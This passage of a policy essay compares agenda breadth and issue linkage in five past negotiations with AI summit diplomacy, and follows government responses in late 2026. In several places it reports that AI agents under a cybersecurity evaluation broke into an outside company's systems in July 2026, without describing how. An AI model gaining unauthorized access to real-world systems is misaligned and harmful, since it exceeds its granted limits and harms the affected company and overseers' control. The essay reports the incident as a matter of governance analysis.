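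Progress slowed while leaders were still meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that grades countries on nuclear security, counted seven countries that eliminated their weapons-usable nuclear material in the two years before its 2014 index. Its 2016 index added only Uzbekistan. Leaders had not yet turned to other issues, so progress may have slowed because the easier removals were finished.

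Russia attended the first three Nuclear Security Summits and skipped the fourth. Its foreign ministry said the summits had played their role and their political agenda was exhausted, according to Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016). A Russian official quoted in MEMRI's *Russia Boycotts US Hosted Nuclear Security Summit* also complained that only past hosts could influence all the working groups. The official said outsiders might see a small group trying to impose its agenda on organisations with far more members. Gary Samore, a former adviser to Obama, told the press that nuclear security had become "a victim of geopolitics", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott*. Samore's explanation is more convincing, because Russia had attended three summits with much the same format and withdrew only after its conflict with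 the West over Ukraine began.

The participants had meanwhile agreed to make the 2016 summit the last, which Holgate attributed to "summit fatigue". They handed the work to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Interpol and two other groups. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes the strengthening of these organisations as a major legacy of the summits, and credits the summits with letting a small coalition act quickly while still working through bodies with wider membership.

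Attention then fell. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) found that the rate of improvement had dropped sharply and linked this to the end of the summits. Three years later, NTI's co-chair reported an actual decline among the countries with the most responsibility for preventing theft or sabotage (Moniz, 2023, *Commentary on the 2023 NTI Index from Ernest J. Moniz*). The IAEA sent only three teams to review countries' physical protection in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic (Holgate, 2025, *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*). These judgements come from people who want governments to do more, but the fall in review missions does not depend on their opinion.

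Holgate, who had worked on nuclear security herself, wrote in a 2025 paper that the COVID-19 pandemic raised the importance of biosecurity "in a zero-sum way that reduced attention and resources for nuclear security". She also blamed American budget cuts and tensions between the major powers, and noted that past progress had permanently removed many of the risks. Biosecurity was never on the summits' agenda. A narrow agenda keeps other subjects from competing for attention at the same meeting, but it can't prevent a new danger from occupying officials in the same ministries.

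Leaving disarmament off the agenda of the nuclear security summits did not settle the dispute about it. When the IAEA took over the summits' work at a ministerial meeting in December 2016, the number of states involved rose from about 50 to 170. Holgate attributed the disappointing result to the countries that had been most active at the summits, which were repeating their old arguments about funding, military material and disarmament, rather than to the larger membership. Some states evidently saw disarmament as tied to nuclear security whether or not it was on the agenda.

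### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) promise to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Peaceful uses and disarmament are both part of the core bargain, although the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament.

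The core promise of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that nuclear weapons would not spread to more countries, has largely held. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The trade may not fully explain the NPT. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. On this account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from preventing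 other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Alliances also reduced demand for these weapons by protecting states that didn't have them.

Disarmament has fared worse than the other two parts of the bargain. One reason may be that states without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage before the promises made to them were kept. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so these states could threaten not to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for stronger disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Middle East promise remained unfulfilled, and a dispute over it kept the 2015 review conference from reaching agreement.

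The 2022 and 2026 NPT review conferences also ended without an agreed text. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the final dispute in 2026 was over a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The five nuclear powers had also worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United States also tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but other states kept it in. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

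Lack of time does not explain that failure well, since diplomats from 130 states had four weeks and the conference president circulated a draft early. He wrote it sparingly to avoid long arguments about wording, and cut it from 13 pages to eight. The shorter text gave Iran and the United States less to argue about, but they still disagreed about the sentence that mattered most to them. The result fits Kimball's judgement in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that states support the treaty strongly in their speeches but follow through weakly.

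### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited eight chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three were halons, used in fire extinguishers. Velasco and colleagues attribute the protocol's success partly to this clearly defined scope.

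The Montreal Protocol's clear scope was not enough to bring in China and India. Both expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and did not want to pay more for CFC substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in 1990, governments created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

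The treaty itself ties the fund to developing countries' obligations. Under the wording adopted in London, those countries' capacity to meet their obligations depends on financial help and the transfer of technology. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with states outside it, so a government that stayed out would lose access to the fund's money and to a market.

Donors refill the fund every three years, and developing countries follow a schedule of cuts that began later than the one for richer countries. Each side can therefore see what the other has done before taking its next step. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs and largely met the deadline. Governments have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals they agreed to ban.

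Other conditions made the bargain easier to reach. A few companies produced most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Substitutes were also in development. If refrigerators could not have worked without CFCs, a fund of the same size would have achieved little.

The Montreal Protocol began with eight chemicals and expanded after its early successes. It now covers nearly 100, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which governments added in 2016. HFCs warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, and companies had adopted them partly to replace CFCs. The protocol already had a fund to help developing countries pay for each addition, and the fund now helps them replace HFCs. Starting with a narrow agenda thus did not prevent governments from taking on a much larger problem later.

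### The UN climate talks

The agendas of the UN climate talks allow a more exact test of whether a growing agenda displaces its core subject, in this case reducing emissions. Allan and Bhandary (2024), in *What's on the Agenda?*, collected all 218 agendas of the negotiating bodies from 1995 to 2019. Three coders sorted every item by the action requested of countries. The agendas contained 502 different items, many of which recurred year after year, for a total of 4,783 entries.

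Almost half of the entries, 2,359, were procedural, such as the election of officers. The next table shows how the other 2,424 divide.

| Subject | Entries | Share | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (national reporting) | 538 | 22% | 1995 |
| Mitigation (reducing emissions) | 534 | 22% | 1995 |
| Finance | 266 | 11% | 1995 |
| Effects of climate policy on other countries | 224 | 9% | 1997 |
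| Technology | 161 | 7% | 1995 |
| Capacity building | 124 | 5% | 1999 |
| Adaptation | 116 | 5% | 1999 |
| Loss and damage | 28 | 1% | 2011 |
| Social issues, such as gender | 21 | 1% | 2013 |
| Six other categories | 412 | 17% | 1995–2000 |

The range of subjects widened, especially after 2007, but mitigation remained one of the two largest. It later declined from 40, 27 and 31 appearances in 2012, 2013 and 2014 to 18 in 2019, while transparency rose from 40, 25 and 28 to 45.

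The newer subjects are unlikely to have caused this apparent displacement, since loss and damage and social issues together had only 49 entries in all those years. Allan and Bhandary suggest instead that countries had less about mitigation left to negotiate together, because each country decides its own emission targets under the Paris Agreement of 2015 and negotiators had finished many of the shared rules by 2019. One would also expect more reporting when countries set their own targets and the others can only check on them.

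A subject can also appear on the agenda many times without governments making progress on it. About half of the repeated mitigation items concerned carbon markets and forests, and few dealt directly with industrial emissions. The most frequently repeated item, emissions from aviation and shipping, returned 38 times, but delegates had not discussed it in substance since 2005. Evidently, a subject can stay on an agenda for years because nobody is willing to settle it or remove it.

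The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It counts an item on education the same as one on loss and damage, which takes far more negotiating time. The bodies that drafted new treaties also kept their agendas short and vague, partly to avoid arguments about them. Such arguments can take a lot of time. In 2016 the African Group and other developing countries thought one body's agenda dealt too much with mitigation, and governments debated it until they had negotiated a new one. Keeping an agenda narrow also takes time if some of the states present want it broader.

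Most of the added subjects are separate from the core issue of emissions. Finance is the main exception, and the 1992 climate convention ties it to emissions in almost the same terms used for the ozone fund. Under the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether richer countries provide money and technology. Many developing countries also made part of their Paris Agreement targets conditional on outside help.

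Linking climate action to funding for poorer countries has worked less well than it did for ozone. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that they first reached this in 2022. Donors and recipients still dispute what should count. Replacing coal and oil also costs far more than replacing a few chemicals, and several large economies earn money from selling these fuels. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1995.

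### The Doha Round

In November 2001, the members of the World Trade Organization opened talks on about 20 subjects under a rule called the single undertaking, which meant that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. The rule was supposed to make it easier to trade concessions, since a country that cut its farm subsidies could be sure of getting lower tariffs on its industrial exports in return.

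The European Union and some other members also wanted rules on investment, competition, government purchasing and customs procedures, known as the Singapore issues after the meeting where ministers first took them up. Many developing countries expected these rules to bring new obligations and little benefit. In September 2003, a ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in a dispute over the Singapore issues, while the farm talks were also deadlocked. The following summer, members dropped all of the issues but customs procedures.

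World Trade Organization members shortened the agenda of the Doha Round by removing three contentious subjects, but the talks still broke down again in July 2008, largely over how far India and other developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from sudden surges in imports. Farm trade was the hardest subject left on the agenda, and also the main reason many countries were negotiating.

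A simple calculation shows how little such pruning may achieve. Suppose each of 20 subjects has a 95 per cent chance of agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

With 17 subjects, the chance of an overall deal rises to only about 42 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a concession on one subject can make agreement on another easier, which was the purpose of the rule. But if agreement on farm trade had a 20 per cent chance, removing other subjects could not raise the chance of an overall deal above 20 per cent.

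Negotiations on customs procedures succeeded after members took them out of the all-or-nothing package. Members concluded a separate agreement in Bali in December 2013, which took effect in 2017. The agreement still contains a smaller linkage, because developing countries may postpone some reforms until they receive help to carry them out. India still held up its formal adoption for several months in 2014 to obtain assurances about its food reserves. Members also agreed in 2015 to end export subsidies for farm products, but most of the original farm agenda remains unresolved.

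### Do ties explain the outcomes better than breadth?

The Doha Round did worst of the five negotiations even though its members tied everything together, so tying issues does not reliably lead to agreement. Because the other four also tied issues in some way, the presence of ties cannot explain why the results differed. The number of subjects fits the ranking of the five cases better, at least at the extremes.

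However, the ranking overstates the success of the narrow negotiations because it is based on how well each one met its own aims. The Nuclear Security Summits met many of their aims, but those aims excluded most of the world's weapons-usable material. The NPT included disarmament and has mostly failed to achieve it, but its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons has lasted more than half a century, while the summits lasted six years.

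The distinction between tied and adjacent issues is more useful for explaining what happened to individual subjects.

| Added issue | Relation to the core | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources (Nuclear Security Summits) | Beside it | Some joint pledges, little attention |
| Disarmament (NPT) | Tied, with no deadline | Stalled |
| Fund for developing countries (Montreal) | Tied and delivered in stages | China and India joined; most targets met |
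| Finance (climate) | Tied, but donors delivered late | Wide membership, weak emission cuts |
| Education and social issues (climate) | Beside it | Few agenda entries, little effect on the core |
| Investment, competition and purchasing (Doha) | Tied, with little for those who objected | Dropped in 2004 |
| Customs procedures (Doha) | Tied at first, later separated | Agreed in 2013 |

Issues added alongside the core ones seem to have had little effect in these cases, good or bad. Education and social issues made up only about 2 per cent of the substantive entries in the climate agendas, and no government is known to have accepted an emission target because of them.

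Tying issues together had larger effects, whether it helped or hindered agreement. It brought in reluctant states when those that had to give something up also received something they wanted, as with the ozone fund, but blocked agreement when it gave more governments a reason to refuse, as with the Singapore issues. It also seems to matter when each side delivers its part. Ozone donors and recipients moved in steps, whereas the nuclear powers had not yet disarmed when most states without nuclear weapons gave up their power to let the NPT lapse.

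Neither the breadth of an agenda nor the ties between its items explains very well what happened to the hardest items. Of the five, governments fully controlled only CFCs, the one with affordable substitutes. Military nuclear material was left off a narrow agenda, and emission cuts progressed slowly on a broad one. Both would have required powerful states to give up something they valued. At the AI summits, which have so far covered access to computing power and the testing of models without linking the two, adding or removing subjects might therefore change less than either side expects.

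Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and hindsight affects both their selection and their classification. Knowing the results makes it easy to call the ozone fund a real tie and climate finance a loose one. A fairer test would have researchers classify the ties in many treaties without knowing how each had turned out. The cases are also not independent. The same disputes between nuclear powers affected the NPT and the Nuclear Security Summits, and the climate negotiators had the Montreal Protocol as a model.

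The technologies differ as well. Hatz lists common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private developers play a large role. She answers that a comparison can still be useful when it shows that a past solution would not work. None of the five negotiations dealt with a technology that a few companies were building and that changed within months. CFCs came closest, since a few companies made most of them, but they had been in use for more than 50 years before governments agreed to limit them.

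The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for responding to new evidence. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list, and the change binds every member about six months later without further ratification. Few treaties allow changes this quickly, but a frontier AI developer can release several new models in six months. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that governments must ratify.

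## Diplomacy before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. The break-in was public by August, when METR published an independent investigation. Governments had already held three large meetings on AI that year, and in the autumn they issued several new texts on frontier models. Comparing the two periods shows what the broad agendas had left in place when concern suddenly rose.

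### The meetings before the break-in

The New Delhi summit in February ended with a declaration that did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In June the G7 leaders met at Évian and had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. According to SecurityWeek, the lunch's theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence".

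*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Évian discussions included sharing information about incidents. But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, whose reporting framework for companies had been updated only a month earlier.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, while La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The organisers grouped the mandate's themes into four clusters, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

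Six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the participation claim's premise that most governments care chiefly about access to AI. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, gave one reason in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), saying that developing countries worried they might fall behind so quickly that they could never catch up.

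Catastrophic risk was still part of the Dialogue. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report there, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told UN News that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. At a private discussion later that month, some participants called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

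The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true, because about 118 countries had taken part in the New Delhi summit, and even if all 193 UN members attended the Dialogue, his figure would leave only 82 with earlier experience. He may have been counting only participation in a shorter list of initiatives, like the one behind the advisory body's finding about 118 excluded countries.

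The two leading AI powers were also organising their own groups. In late June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in mid-July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September the leaders of Norway, Finland and 18 other countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published a joint statement. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", though it does not name the July break-in. The signatories made three demands:

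1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

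The statement uses "risk" five times in about 240 words, or 21 times per 1,000 words, compared with 15.9 in the Bletchley Declaration. One sentence more or less would change the rate in such a short text, but the contrast with New Delhi is plain. The signatories also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". With that clause they acknowledged the main concern of developing countries, and they kept the rest of the text on frontier security.

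By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The article also reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017, according to a count by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

That increase is weak evidence of any effect from the July break-in, because the baseline year, 2017, was five years before the release of ChatGPT. Many leaders may have begun to mention AI in 2023 or 2024. A figure for September 2025 would be a much better baseline, and researchers could calculate one from the published speeches.

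### Who signed in September

The table sorts the first 20 countries by the earliest AI summit text that each had endorsed in its own name. It uses the lists for Bletchley, Seoul and the 2025 statement of the AI Action Summit.

| Earliest text endorsed | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 10 | Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
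| Paris, 2025 | 7 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Norway, South Africa |
| None of these | 3 | Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova |

Half of the countries in the initiative, including Norway and Finland, which led it, had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Seven of them had joined the summit series in Paris. This is some of the better evidence for the participation claim, because states that joined under a broad agenda later backed specific demands about frontier models. However, four of the seven are EU members, and the EU had endorsed the Declaration on their behalf.

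Support from Kenya and Singapore was expected, since both had backed the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds and belong to the network of safety institutes. Support from Kazakhstan and South Africa was less predictable. Neither has a frontier developer, and South Africa backed this text on control after not endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which focused on access and adoption. No Latin American or Caribbean country was among the first signatories, although 13 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

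None of the governments that had hosted an AI summit signed the call at first. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Britain, France and India among the missing countries, along with the United States, China and Japan. South Korea was also missing. The United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier, but that text was broad and mentioned no particular danger, while the call was narrow and included mandatory testing. The two countries may therefore have held back at first because of the call's demands rather than its narrow subject.

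### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which governments and companies made joint commitments. Sources disagree about how many states endorsed it, mainly because it stayed open for signature.

| Date of count | Source | States or leaders | Companies or AI leaders |
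|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Prime Minister of Canada | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | Government of the Netherlands | 9 | 9 |
| 20 November | Gill, in Global Issues | 17 | 10 |
| 23 November | Macron, in allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Macron counted heads of state and government, so a country with two signing leaders could be counted twice in his total.

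The wording also varies slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They singled out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, all of which the New Delhi declaration had left out. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover a case like the July break-in, which happened during an evaluation rather than after a release.

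Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. The text sets no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. Mistral signed it, though five months earlier it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Google and Meta, which had made the same promise in Seoul, did not sign.

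The United States and China did not sign either. But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, and he is much more senior than the adviser sent to Geneva in July.

The participants listed the earlier work they were building on: the G7's Hiroshima process and Évian meeting, the Seoul company commitments, a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and the Call for Control. They also recognised the role of the network of safety institutes. They did not mention the New Delhi declaration or the 2025 Paris statement, although Macron had hosted the Paris meeting. The only products of the summit series they cited came from Seoul, a small summit with a moderately broad agenda.

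Macron's government was still interested in growth. On 2 December it published another "Paris call", this time on European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. On the same day it announced a public-private initiative for research on sovereign AI, as the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) records. France had combined safety and investment in one summit in February 2025, but in late 2026 it addressed them in separate texts. This is closer to the two-track proposal, and it evidently did not require France to choose between the subjects.

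### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They planned no negotiated text, excluded military AI, and devoted one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

At the meeting, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply these on their own. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had described the idea beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres leaves office at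 the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

The summit's final appeal has a different focus from its title. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Someone who accepts the displacement claim could see this as the agenda drifting within a single day.

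That would be partly unfair, since capacity can mean the ability to deal with danger. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could not do much with a warning that an AI system was attacking its banks. The scientific panel also recommended that countries test models in their own languages, which could reveal weak safeguards. The chip pools are harder to classify, because a country could use them to test models or to build a farming app, and the published accounts of the appeal mention no share reserved for testing.

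Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley discussed what a small state could demand. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could enter markets.

Both proposed a form of issue linkage. In the earlier bargaining example, state S had little to offer except its consent to testing rules. A country that buys AI services can also offer or withhold its business. Barbados alone is too small a market to influence a developer, but several dozen countries imposing the same condition might be large enough. Broad membership would then help frontier security in a practical way that doesn't depend on members hosting data centres or voting at the UN.

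### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, dealt with the subject mainly between themselves. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This channel is the closest that governments came that autumn to agreeing on a working instrument for cross-border incidents, though the agreement does not show that anyone has used it.

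Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their disagreement. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

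Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Most of the other forums could not have produced this agreement because they exclude military AI.

The talks involved only two countries but covered many issues, including tariffs, farm products and oil shipments. AI incidents were evidently still on the agenda, but the two sides do not seem to have traded concessions on one issue for concessions on another. China wants advanced chips, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on them, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with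 this competition. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected it to test the improvement in relations. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether broad agendas had shut security out

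Governments reacted quickly to the break-in. The Call for Control came eleven weeks after the end of the Global Dialogue, and its signatories asked in some detail for testing, shared incident reports and verification. This suggests that years of talks about growth had not made governments unable or unwilling to discuss catastrophic risk. The theory of punctuated equilibrium allows for this kind of sudden return to an issue.

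Participants in the broad forums had also kept working on the subject. On the day the Call appeared, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks was "already in our hands". She had helped to lead the Dialogue's safety work and so had a reason to think well of it, but the safety cluster and the panel's report existed before the break-in became public.

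The speed of the response is weaker evidence than it looks, because 240 words can be written quickly. Governments might have reacted just as fast without the Global Dialogue or the summits after Bletchley. Norway and Finland have well-staffed foreign ministries that could recognize the dangers of AI without a seven-part agenda. Kazakhstan and South Africa better support the participation claim, but a statement from either government that the earlier meetings had influenced its decision would be stronger evidence than its appearance on both lists.

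### Whether any instrument was ready

A different criticism of the broad agendas is that they left governments less prepared, not less interested. The autumn texts partly support this, because they are worded as if work was just starting. In September the signatories wanted to "explore creating" an institution, in Paris they would consider "exploring whether" a mechanism would help, and in Bridgetown Guterres invited governments to "begin discussions".

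The clearest gap is in risk thresholds. Under the Call for Control, a new institution would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but governments never finished the thresholds they had planned in Seoul. With those thresholds, governments could have decided in August 2026 how serious the break-in was and what the developer had to do.

When the break-in happened, the next summit was 11 months away, and governments turned instead to the UN, a meeting at the Élysée and bilateral talks. That counts against the participation claim and against the hope that a scheduled summit would be useful after an incident. But any annual summit is poorly suited to emergencies, and a series confined to frontier security would have had the same gap unless it had officials on call between meetings.

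The participants in Paris already had the network of safety institutes and the Seoul company commitments to build on.

It is also unclear whether a narrower agenda would have produced the missing instruments. A system for reporting incidents needs the participation of the country where the developer is based, and the American government had rejected global governance of AI well before July. It agreed to a channel with China, a rival whose AI systems it considers dangerous, but declined to sign texts with its allies. This suggests that it declined more because it objected to multilateral obligations than because it lacked time to consider them.

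### Other explanations for the change

Concern about frontier models was already rising before the break-in. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models up to 30 days before release. Shortly before the Évian summit, Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a government directive about a possible security problem. The break-in may have strengthened a trend that would have led to a statement like the Call for Control anyway.

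Models were also becoming more capable. Tanner and colleagues cite the scientific panel's estimate that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Seven months passed between the New Delhi summit and the Call. At those rates, the length would have grown by a factor of between

2^(7/7) = 2 and 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

A government could reasonably have become more worried over that period even if no agent had ever escaped a test.

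People inside the industry were raising alarms at the same time. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. The Call mentioned both the incidents and warnings from leading scientists and executives, but did not indicate which had mattered more to its signatories. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres could also point to recent technological outages and cyberattacks.

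Domestic and alliance politics gave some governments further motives. SecurityWeek reported that the White House's dispute with Anthropic had added to European distrust of American dominance in AI. A European leader who shared that distrust might want an international institution to supervise frontier models whether or not the models were becoming more dangerous. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. This could explain why Britain signed the Paris Call after staying out of the Call for Control.

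The diplomatic calendar also made some cluster of autumn statements likely in any year. World leaders meet in New York every September, and the Paris Call coincided with the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. Drafts of the Call for Control would help to separate the effect of the calendar from that of the break-in. If Norwegian and Finnish officials had begun writing it in the spring, the break-in could not have prompted it, though it may have affected how the Call was received.

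### Plans for 2027

The Swiss government set the outline of the Geneva summit on 12 August, after the break-in but before the Call for Control. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will carry out the plans. The budget is about six million Swiss francs, and sponsors are to have no influence on the event.

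Neither priority mentions frontier models, though the second could include them. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti had said that Switzerland wanted to stress the participation of developing countries, among other questions. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, adds that the UN's telecommunications agency and other UN partners will co-host the summit. The published plans are therefore about as broad as New Delhi's, but the organisers have to take into account ten months of events that they could not have foreseen when they chose the motto.

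Gianotti's programme will be a fairer test of diplomatic attention than the statements of autumn 2026, because the break-in will be almost a year old by June 2027. A session in which governments report on shared incident channels or thresholds would show that the attention had lasted. The Global Dialogue holds its second session in New York in May, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. Guterres's deadline for a framework on AI risk is in November 2027.
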